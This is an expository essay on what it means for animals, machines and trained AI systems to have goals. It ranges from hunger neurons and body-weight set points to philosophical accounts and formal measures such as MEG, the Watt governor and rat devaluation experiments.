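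*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of neurons near the preoptic area in mice that is active only in mothers that are producing milk. Prolactin makes these neurons sensitive to oxytocin, a hormone with a role in birth and milk release, and stimulating them artificially increases care in virgins. They act on a second group of neurons, involved in parenting by both sexes, where male sex hormones promote aggression towards pups. Whether an adult mouse nurses a pup or attacks it therefore depends partly on which hormones have acted on much the same circuit.

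### Hunger neurons and the sight of food

Hunger seems to fit Hull's idea of a drive better than parenting does, because a lack of energy is a definite bodily need. Some neurons in the hypothalamus release a substance called AgRP. They become active when an animal is short of energy, and stimulating them makes a mouse eat. One would expect them to stay active until the mouse had eaten and nutrients had reached its blood.

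In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded from these neurons in freely moving mice using light signals. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* describes how the neurons' activity reset very quickly when a hungry mouse detected food, well before it ate anything. The size of the change depended on how appealing the food was and how much energy it contained. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety*, a 2025 study, traces part of the effect to a pathway from the sense of smell.

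When a mouse notices food, its energy reserves have not yet changed, so the fall in the neurons' activity cannot signal that the deficit has gone. *Sense of Smell* goes further and concludes that the neurons do not sense nutritional state at all, but their activity rises with a deficit. Because it also falls when food appears, it seems to track something like a need for food that the animal has no immediate prospect of meeting. This "prospect" need not be a thought about the future, since a learned link between a smell and the meal that usually follows would be enough.

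Mice keep eating after these neurons have quieted, whereas an animal that acted only to quiet them could stop as soon as it had found food. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes food-restricted mice that could lick a spout for liquid food for at least 45 minutes. In its example neuron, firing fell dramatically after feeding began and was far below its earlier level over the 45 minutes. Either the neurons' earlier activity has an effect that outlasts it, or the taste of the food keeps the mice eating.

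Researchers also disagree about whether activity in these neurons is unpleasant. Berridge reports that mice may avoid a flavour they tasted while experimenters stimulated the neurons, which suggests the activity is unpleasant, but in other experiments mice worked to switch the neurons on. He suspects that drive reduction will prove as incomplete an explanation here as it was for the electrode experiments of the 1960s.

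### Set point and settling point

Over months and years, most adults eat nearly as much energy as they use. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that a typical middle-aged man in western Europe who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27% more energy than he spent. The obvious explanation is a set point, a stored reference value that a regulator compares with the current state. The brain would hold a target for body fat, as a thermostat holds a target temperature, and adjust appetite and energy use whenever body fat departed from it.

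A settling point could produce the same stability without a target. Speakman and colleagues compare it to a lake. Rain flows in, and water flows out faster as the lake gets deeper. The level settles where outflow equals inflow. If the rain increases, the lake settles at a higher level. Body weight could behave this way because a heavier body uses more energy.

Suppose that a woman eats 2,400 kcal a day and uses 30 kcal a day for each kilogram she weighs. Her weight *W* stops changing when intake equals expenditure:

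2,400 = 30*W*, so *W* = 80 kg.

If she now eats 150 kcal more each day, she gains weight until 2,550 = 30*W*, which gives 85 kg. If she goes back to 2,400 kcal, her weight returns to 80 kg. No part of the calculation treats 80 kg as a target, though an observer might think her body had been defending that weight.

Intake and expenditure also match exactly at both weights. The close match over long periods is therefore poor evidence for a set point, since a settling point would produce it too. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* nevertheless cites a similar error of 0.2% as an indication of autonomous regulation. The overfed monkeys in the same article are much better evidence, because their appetite changed.

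Now add a regulator that cuts her intake by 120 kcal a day for every kilogram above 80. Her intake is 2,550 − 120(*W* − 80), and her weight is stable when

2,550 − 120(*W* − 80) = 30*W*, so 12,150 = 150*W* and *W* = 81 kg.

The same temptation to eat more raises her weight by 1 kg instead of 5. At 81 kg she eats 2,430 kcal, so the regulator has cancelled 120 of the extra 150 kcal.

A regulator also makes weight settle sooner. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, gives the characteristic time, in which about 63% of the change happens, as *ρ*/(*k* + *ε*). Here *ρ* is the energy content of a kilogram of weight change, *k* the change in appetite per kilogram and *ε* the change in expenditure per kilogram. With a conventional figure of 7,700 kcal for *ρ*, the characteristic time is 7,700/30, or about 257 days, for the woman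 without a regulator, and 7,700/150, or about 51 days, with one.

Hall's estimates for people are close to these invented numbers. In his model, appetite rises by about 95 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, while expenditure falls by about 25 kcal a day. If appetite responded equally to weight gain, which his estimates do not establish, a lasting push of 150 kcal a day would change weight by 150/(95 + 25) = 1.25 kg. If only expenditure responded, the same push would change weight by 6 kg.

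The figure of 95 comes from research on a class of diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, so patients lose energy without deciding to eat less. According to the review *SGLT-2i*, they lose about 300 to 360 kcal a day, yet their weight loss is 50 to 75% smaller than expected from this energy loss. This is probably because they eat more. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* points out that researchers inferred the extra eating from models of body weight and did not measure appetite or food intake directly.

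Hall's model also fits the different time courses of weight loss under diet, drugs and surgery. In a trial of calorie restriction, weight levelled off after about 12 months, and the best-fitting appetite response was 82 kcal per kilogram. With the drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, and with gastric bypass surgery, weight levelled off at about 24 months, and the fitted response was between 48 and 58 kcal per kilogram. Hall concludes that these treatments weaken the feedback between weight and appetite. His results are preliminary, and he fitted the model to average weights from published trials, not to individual patients' weights.

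Starvation provides more direct evidence of active regulation. In the Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues reported in 1950, volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost a quarter of their body weight. Afterwards they overate and regained weight rapidly. If weight merely settled, they should have gone back to their old eating habits and drifted back to their old weight. Speakman and colleagues add that the overeating depended partly on how much fat, and to a lesser extent lean tissue, each person had lost. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, could signal the loss of fat to the brain. People whose leptin gene does not work are extremely hungry and become very obese.

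A single fixed set point nevertheless explains other facts badly. Obesity has become much more common in many countries since the 1980s, and people tend to gain weight when they marry or move from Asia to the West. Obese people usually have plenty of leptin, and injecting more reduces weight much less than expected if leptin were the main signal to a fixed target. Some researchers reply that the target itself moves, and *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* suggests that chronic overeating may raise it. Speakman and colleagues object that a value which shifts with marriage or television is not a "set" point. Unless the target can be measured independently of body weight, the theory fits almost any outcome.

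Speakman and colleagues prefer a model with two limits. Below the lower limit the body strongly resists further loss, above the upper limit it resists further gain, and between them weight depends mostly on the environment. The review *Obesity* gives an evolutionary argument for this model. Fat lowers the risk of starvation but raises the risk from predators, and over a wide range the two effects roughly cancel out, so selection would only weakly favour any one weight. The upper limit is the weak part of the proposal. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* says that nobody knows how the body keeps weight below it.

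*Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports no consensus on any of these models and suggests that biological control is unlikely to be apparent in affluent societies, where environment and culture can override it. Still, the evidence favours active resistance to weight loss, which a purely passive settling point cannot explain. Resistance to weight gain looks weaker in most people, and the food supply and habits have a large effect on where weight settles.

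Active resistance to weight change still does not show that the brain stores a target weight. The regulator in the example cuts intake by 120 kcal for each kilogram above 80, but its rule, 2,550 − 120(*W* − 80), can be rewritten as 12,150 − 120*W*, which keeps the woman's weight near 80 kg without containing the number 80. A body in which appetite simply falls as fat increases would behave the same way. Bar, Karin and colleagues (2023), in *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism*, propose a model of this general kind for leptin, in which the stable level of fat lies where two curves cross. One curve gives the fat that results from each level of eating, and the other gives the eating that results from each level of fat. To show a set point in the strict sense, researchers would have to find something in the brain that fixes the defended weight and that they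 could change separately from the signals from fat.

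## Judging goals from behaviour alone

Some philosophers and scientists have tried to define goals by behaviour alone. On their accounts, a system has a goal if it behaves in a certain way, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour, so nobody has to look for a stored target such as a set point. Such a definition could apply equally to hens, thermostats and trained networks, and observers could test by experiment whether a system meets it. But it has proved hard to say what kind of behaviour should count.

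### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce its distance from a goal. The goose does this when she steers a slipping egg.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a fuller account in 1977, drawing on Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 work. As Okasha explains, Nagel held that goal-directed systems have plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence is the ability to stay on course despite disturbances because the system's parts compensate for them. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90%. The kidneys excrete more water when someone drinks a lot and retain it when she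 sweats.

A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties. It comes to rest at the base from any point on the side, and it returns if someone pushes it away. To exclude the marble, Nagel added a condition from Sommerhoff called orthogonality. Roughly, the disturbance and the response that offsets it must be able to vary independently. The amount a person drinks does not by itself determine what her kidneys do, and diseased kidneys may not respond. But the marble's displacement determines the force that brings it back. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. One reason may be that kidneys obey physical laws too, so whether the two quantities count as independent depends on how much of the mechanism the observer includes.

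A salmon whose home stream has dried up is a harder case for the feedback account. The fish still swims up the river, and most people would say it is still trying to reach the stream. But nothing in the water can indicate the distance to a stream that no longer exists. Okasha thinks this undermines any definition based on feedback alone. A defender could reply that the salmon still compares the water with a remembered smell. That is plausible, since salmon find their way home partly by smell, but it appeals to a memory inside the fish, so the account no longer rests on behaviour alone.

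Behavioural accounts do better with Wright's plankton. An experimenter can separate the goal of their movement from its function by moving a lamp in a tank without predators, which changes the light but not the danger. But this test can't show whether the plankton are keeping the light around them constant or only the activity of their own light-sensitive cells, because moving the lamp changes both.

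### Mayr's evolved programs

Mayr agreed that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint, but he thought it only made the process more precise. He considered the evolved program essential. Because the program exists before the behaviour begins, the future goal does not have to cause anything in the present. This account still holds if the salmon's stream has dried up, because the salmon carries the same program either way. Mayr called a program closed if the genes fix its instructions and open if experience can modify it. The salmon's program would have to be open, since its genes could hardly specify the stream where it hatched.

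Nagel objected that the knee jerk is programmed too, though it does not seem to have a goal. He also argued that people judge confidently what an animal is trying to do without seeing its program, so they must be relying on something else. Okasha rejects this second argument because it confuses how people recognise goal-directed behaviour with what makes it goal-directed. People can do the first without knowing the second, just as they could recognise gold long before they knew anything about atoms.

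Mayr's account does not settle whether the plankton's program encodes constant light or safety from predators as its endpoint.

Okasha rejects both views. He argues that no version of the systems account excludes the marble, picks out a single goal for each process and allows for goals that are absent or never reached. The account also fits human beings badly, because people often give up or change their minds halfway and their behaviour still counts as purposive. He thinks Mayr was right to look for an internal cause, but that the program is at best a metaphor. Genes do not work as a fixed set of instructions, because their activity depends heavily on conditions inside and outside the organism. Okasha would therefore replace the program with an inner representation.

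His main objection to behavioural accounts is that what a system does is consistent with many different goals. He allows that considering what it *would* do in other circumstances might help, but doubts that this is enough. Several AI researchers have since developed formal accounts of goal-directedness, some of which depend on such hypothetical behaviour.

### Systems that return to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, offers a definition similar to Nagel's. An optimizing system is one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition covers the system as a whole, so one can apply it without first dividing the system into an agent and its environment.

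One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the right answer. Flint says that the first guess can be any number, but the code he gives has a smaller basin of attraction than that. A negative guess leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of zero makes the program stop at once.

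A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system on this definition, though a weak one, because it recovers from a push but not from a barrier across its path. With a robot added to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the barrier too. Nagel tried to exclude the marble, but Flint therefore treats the difference as one of degree, which he calls robustness. He also considers retargetability, which is whether a very small change to the system would give it a different target. Changing a few memory registers could send a robot to a new destination, but no comparable change would make the ball roll somewhere else. Lehrman's doves are perhaps nearer to the robot, since an injection of progesterone was enough to make them sit on eggs.

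The definition does not distinguish a set point from a settling point. The woman whose weight settles at 80 kg counts as an optimizing system with or without a regulator, although the regulator makes her weight more robust. The online essay *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions would count any system that starts in a basin of attraction, while most people reserve "optimization" for something more surprising. The definition also does not specify how small the target set must be compared with the basin. It is useful for describing how reliably a system reaches an end, but it does little to help decide whether the end belongs to any particular part of the system.

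### Agents and devices

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, an observer takes the intentional stance towards something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts the behaviour from physical laws and the thing's physical make-up. According to Okasha, Dennett thought it a mistake to ask whether an animal's behaviour really comes from beliefs and desires, because the only question is whether describing the animal in those terms is useful.

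Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. Describing a system as a device means specifying its response to each input, while describing it as an agent means specifying a goal and deriving the behaviour from it. They begin with three cases from Dennett. Newton's laws easily predict a falling stone's parabolic path, which "wanting" to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play strongly by reacting to the board without searching ahead. It is still easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

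In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions set the triangle's next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The agent descriptions gave the triangle one of the balloons as a goal and assumed that it usually took a shortest route. Orseau and colleagues started by giving the two groups of descriptions equal probability, then used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the triangle's path.

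When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device over an agent by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. They still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because few simple rules would have taken it there at all. A random path was classed as a device with 92% probability, although neither kind of description fitted it well.

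The verdict can depend heavily on which descriptions are compared. In one case, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. The device description fitted much better if the agent descriptions allowed only one goal for the whole path, but the agent description was overwhelmingly more probable once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. They accept this kind of dependence and call the resulting probability subjective. A confident verdict against a goal may therefore only reflect a poor choice of descriptions to compare.

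### What a system would do if its actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

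They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. In both cases the figures are reversed. If the mouse has time to learn about the change and starts going left, its earlier choice was sensitive to the consequences.

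The same method can distinguish what the mouse values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

A marble fails this test because it would roll to the base even if something there destroyed it. A thermostat also fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way. After training, the policy usually no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment.

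The test would probably give the same result for many instincts. If sitting on eggs cooled them, a hen on her first nest would presumably still sit, but over many generations selection would favour hens that did not. The test is hard to apply to individual animals in such cases because they need a chance to learn, and a salmon that spawns once and dies cannot try again. Fabre's wasps had more chances, and some stopped inspecting their burrows after two or three repetitions.

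Kenton and colleagues also criticise Flint's definition because it does not identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Their own method has a related weakness, because whether it finds an agent depends on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese is. The same mouse can therefore count as an agent in one diagram and not in another, even though both diagrams describe the same causes and effects.

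### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out this problem and propose a score in place of a yes-or-no verdict. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer first chooses a candidate goal in the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. She then models how a system with that goal would behave at every level of success it could achieve. For each level she uses the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid adding assumptions. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The score is the advantage that the best of these models has over random guessing in predicting what the system does. In slightly simplified notation,

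MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *q* is a model policy for the chosen goal, and the maximum is over all such policies. At each decision, the system observes *s* and then takes action *d*, one of *n* available actions. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, knows which side the cheese is on and turns towards it 90% of the time. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Each model policy turns towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the one that best predicts this mouse has a probability of 0.9. Its average log probability is

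0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time and get −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that turns at random scores 0.

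The score measures how strongly behaviour supports the hypothesis of a goal over the hypothesis of random movement. If the first mouse makes ten choices and finds the cheese nine times, that sequence is about 40 times as probable under its actual policy as under random turning. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well.

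MEG compares a goal only with chance, so it cannot replace Orseau and colleagues' comparison between goals and mechanical rules. A mouse with a reflex of turning towards the smell of cheese would score as high as a mouse that planned its route. If an observer treated the marble's direction of travel as a decision, the marble would get the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the corner beyond it. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 nats with respect to its reward. When they extended the goal to four squares in each direction, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier task. They then searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The score under the function they found stayed between 32 and 36 for every goal size, because the best policy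 always headed for the nearest squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal than the reward required. The search was imperfect, since for the single square it found a score of only 34.3, although the actual reward gave 37.8.

### Objections to behavioural measures

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse in a grid with the cheese removed. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for it behaves no differently from one wandering at random. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

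MEG, however, gives a system a score of 0 for any goal it cannot affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that no behaviour could then score higher, so a 0 does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. As with the salmon without a stream, an observer can find out what the mouse without cheese is looking for only by watching it where the thing exists.

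In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how one models the case, because the mouse's choices lead to different intermediate states. But if all these states have the same utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the only model policy left is the random one. The mouse therefore scores 0 with respect to the hole. It could score more only if the observer assigned different utilities to different routes, which would mean testing for a different goal.

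Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any protein or an end to its hunger, and it might want it now or be content to wait. Experiments can separate some of these possibilities, for example by offering the mouse a different food or delaying the meal. But one can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and no finite series of experiments can test them all. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the choice of variables. If the candidate goals include the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, since one can say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the description of the goal, and suggest penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

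Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. The observer must model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become impractical. Ring doves present a similar problem, because each bird's behaviour changes the other's hormones. But as Rajcic and Søgaard accept, failing to measure something does not prove that it is absent.

Looking inside the system may not solve these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to identify which task a network had learned from its parameters. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Running each network on both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned, so its parameters must contain the difference in some form that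 the program missed. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two classes has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a model fits a system, although they accept that such measures can be useful. This is fair if it means the score depends on the variables, environment and alternatives that a researcher chooses. But researchers who agree on these should calculate the same score, and they can argue about whether the choices were reasonable.

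### Warm eggs or more chicks

These measures can score how well a goal fits an animal's behaviour, but they cannot always distinguish one goal from another. Suppose a broody hen repeatedly has the choice of returning to her nest or staying away, and she returns 90% of the time. Her eggs stay warm only if she returns. Cold eggs never hatch, and warm ones hatch 80% of the time. Returning is therefore worth 1 if her goal is warm eggs and 0.8 if her goal is chicks, while staying away is worth 0 in both cases. MEG does not depend on the scale of the utilities, so both goals score 0.37.

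MacDermott and colleagues prove a more general result. If sitting affects the number of chicks only by warming the eggs, and nothing else connects the two, the hen must score at least as high for warm eggs as for chicks. Even a hen that wanted chicks would appear to want warm eggs at least as much, so watching her for longer under the same conditions would not show which she wanted.

To separate the two goals, an experimenter could first give the hen a chance to learn that the infertile eggs in a differently marked nest never hatch, then give her that nest half the time. Returning to the infertile eggs warms them but produces no chicks. The table gives the average score for two possible hens.

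| What the hen does | Score for warm eggs | Score for chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to both nests 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Returns to fertile eggs 90% of the time and to infertile eggs 50% of the time | 0.08 | 0.18 |

A hen that wants only chicks has no reason to sit on infertile eggs or to avoid them, so if chicks are her goal, we would predict that she returns to them half the time. The first hen's behaviour is therefore easier to predict if we assume her goal is warm eggs, and the second's if we assume it is chicks. MacDermott and colleagues' result does not rule out the second hen, because the marking on the nest now provides another connection between her behaviour and the number of chicks.

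Real hens probably resemble the first one, since broody hens sit even on empty nests. But this observation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a hen that has never seen an egg hatch has had no chance to learn which eggs produce chicks, and each lesson would take about three weeks. She might keep returning to infertile eggs because chicks do not matter to her, or because she has not yet learned that these eggs will not hatch.

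Sitting on an empty nest is also evidence that warm eggs are not her goal. An experiment could heat the eggs from below so that they stayed warm without her. If she then left them more often, that would suggest their temperature matters to her. If she sat as much as before, contact with the eggs or the nest would explain her behaviour better.

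## What it takes to represent a goal

A broody hen's behavior doesn't always show whether she is trying to keep eggs warm or stay in contact with a nest. Another approach is to look for something inside her that represents one of these outcomes. This requires a criterion for when an inner state represents something, and philosophers have struggled to agree on one.

A representation is a state that carries information about something and that a system uses to deal with that thing. The needle of a fuel gauge represents the petrol in the tank because a driver relies on it to decide when to stop. A tree's rings correlate with its age but don't represent it, because nothing in the tree uses them to keep track of time. Most philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong, as the needle is if it sticks at half full while the tank empties.

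### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett distinguished three ways a system can represent information. Information is explicit if the system contains a physical structure that expresses it, such as a formula, and a mechanism that can read the structure. It is implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. A timetable that lists a departure at 9:10 and a journey of 50 minutes contains the arrival time only implicitly. Information is tacit if it is built into the way the system works and no part of the system expresses it. Dennett's example was a pocket calculator, which adds correctly without storing the truths of arithmetic.

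Goals can be tacit too. In an earlier essay, Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program expressed such an aim, and the tendency emerged from rules about other things.

It is clearer to call a tacit goal the goal of the behaviour than a represented goal. If tacit goals counted as represented, having a goal would be the same as representing one, and a hen on her first nest would represent chicks simply because her disposition to sit tends to produce them. An implicit goal, which follows from the system's explicit goals, is also not represented until the system works it out.

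### Describing and directing

Dennett's distinction concerns how a system holds information. It leaves open whether the information describes how things are or directs the system to change them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but the shopper's list directs what he buys, as a represented goal has to direct what a system does. If the list has butter on it and his basket holds margarine, he has bought the wrong thing. The detective's list describes what the shopper buys, so if it has the same mismatch, the detective has made a mistake in writing it.

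Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, argued in 1995 that the simplest representations both describe the world and direct action. She named them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* stories. One of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food, which signals to her chicks that food is there and directs them to come. The chicks need not form a belief about food and then combine it with a desire to eat. Millikan thought that keeping descriptions and directions separate is a more advanced ability, because the animal then also needs a way to combine them.

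A male stickleback's response to a red belly may depend on a state that both registers a rival and directs an attack. That state would be a representation with a directive side, but it would direct an attack on the fish in front of him and need not represent keeping a territory or producing offspring.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a more detailed account of what determines a representation's content. On Shea's view, an inner state represents something if it correlates with that thing or resembles it in structure, and if the system uses this relation to perform a task. The task must be to produce an outcome that the system reaches reliably, and natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must explain why it does so. A hen's task could therefore be to hatch chicks even if none of her inner states represented chicks.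 For a state to represent them, the processes that control her sitting would have to use such a relation between that state and chicks. A hormone level that rises when she touches eggs does not obviously meet this condition.

A represented goal could guide behaviour as a set point does, by being compared with the current state. Okasha thinks some goal-directed animal behaviour works this way, but not all of it.

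### The Watt governor

In the late eighteenth century, James Watt fitted his steam engines with a device that kept their speed nearly constant. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms close the valve and slow the engine, and falling arms open it.

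The philosopher Tim van Gelder used this governor in 1995 to argue that a system can control something well without representing it. He contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. That device would represent the speed at several stages. Watt's governor has no such stages, because its arms affect the valve at the same time as the valve affects the arms through the engine.

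The obvious candidate for a representation is the angle of the arms. At a steady speed, the angle *θ* from the vertical satisfies

cos *θ* = *g* / (*l* Ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms and Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 revolutions per minute and about 60° at 60. Van Gelder replied that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representation, and that correlation alone does not amount to it. The correlation is also exact only when the speed is steady. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind. He thought that equations for how the arms and the engine influence each other capture their relation better than the idea of one standing for the other.

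William Bechtel answered in 1998 that the angle of the arms does stand for the speed, because the valve mechanism uses it that way. The valve has to open and close according to the speed, and the arms are there to put the speed into a form that can move the valve. This persuasively explains why the governor has arms. The lag is not a serious objection, since a fuel gauge can lag behind the petrol level and still represent it. Van Gelder's equations don't rule out a representation either, because they describe how the parts move, while Bechtel was describing what the arms are for.

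But the dispute is mostly about whether the governor represents the engine's actual speed, and a represented goal would have to stand for the desired speed. Suppose that the valve is fully open at 50 revolutions per minute, fully closed at 60, and opens in proportion in between, and that the engine needs steam in proportion to its load. At half the maximum load, the valve must be half open, so the engine settles at 55 revolutions per minute. At 80%, it settles at 52. The settling speed changes with the load, and the governor does not compare it with anything.

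The length of a rod in the governor's linkage nevertheless arguably represents the desired speed. If an engineer lengthens the rod, the valve may close at 65 revolutions per minute instead of 60, and the engine will run faster under every load. The length then records the speed she chose, and she could mark a scale of speeds beside the rod. If Bechtel is right that the arm angle is a representation because the valve uses it, it is hard to deny that the rod's length is one too, since it affects the valve in much the same way and someone adjusts it to set the speed. In a governor that nobody ever adjusts, the length is just one of many fixed features that determine the speed at which the engine settles, and the desired speed is at most tacit. An instinct resembles this unadjusted governor if selection has fixed the relevant features and nothing in the animal's lifetime resets them.

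### The devaluation test

Psychologists cannot inspect an animal's goals directly, so they have looked for experiments that reveal them. Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. As Okasha explains, the goal criterion requires the action to depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The instrumental criterion requires the action to depend on the causal relation between it and the outcome, so that the animal can learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. An action that fails these criteria is a habit.

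Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the goal criterion in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one of the foods unattractive by letting the rats eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

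The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food, though they did not stop altogether. Both groups had been ill, so illness does not explain the difference. The experimenters also had to withhold food during the test, because otherwise a rat could have learned to stop pressing by tasting the unpleasant pellets it earned. If the original rewards had merely strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, that tendency should have been equally strong in both groups. The rats must have retained something about which food the lever produced and combined it with their new aversion.

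In a 1982 study, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 rewards were sensitive to devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 were not. Practice had apparently turned the action into a habit. The same animal can thus begin an action with a represented goal and later make the same movement without one.

An outcome's value as a goal can also depend on experience. Bernard Balleine reported in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry pressed just as much when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full. Apparently a rat has to eat the pellets on a full stomach to learn that they are worth less to it then, so hunger affects their value partly through what the rat has learned about eating in each state.

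Okasha considers Dickinson's criteria too strict, particularly the instrumental one. An animal that can learn which action causes which reward can reason from means to ends, but he thinks an animal without this ability could still act on states resembling beliefs and desires. Other researchers have credited birds with goals on different grounds. Carolyn Ristau studied piping plovers, which pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches their young. Because the display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves, she concluded that the plover wants to lead the predator away. Nicola Clayton and colleagues similarly argued that scrub jays have beliefs and desires, because the birds delay hiding food while others are watching.

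Okasha would accept that behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. He admits that this is vaguer than Dickinson's proposal. It also makes the verdict depend on how good researchers are at finding simpler explanations. The objection to the instrumental criterion is fair if it is meant as a definition, because an animal might represent a goal but be poor at learning how to reach it. As evidence, Dickinson's tests are still better than an impression of flexibility. A useful test would be whether a plover stops its display if the display repeatedly draws a predator towards its young.

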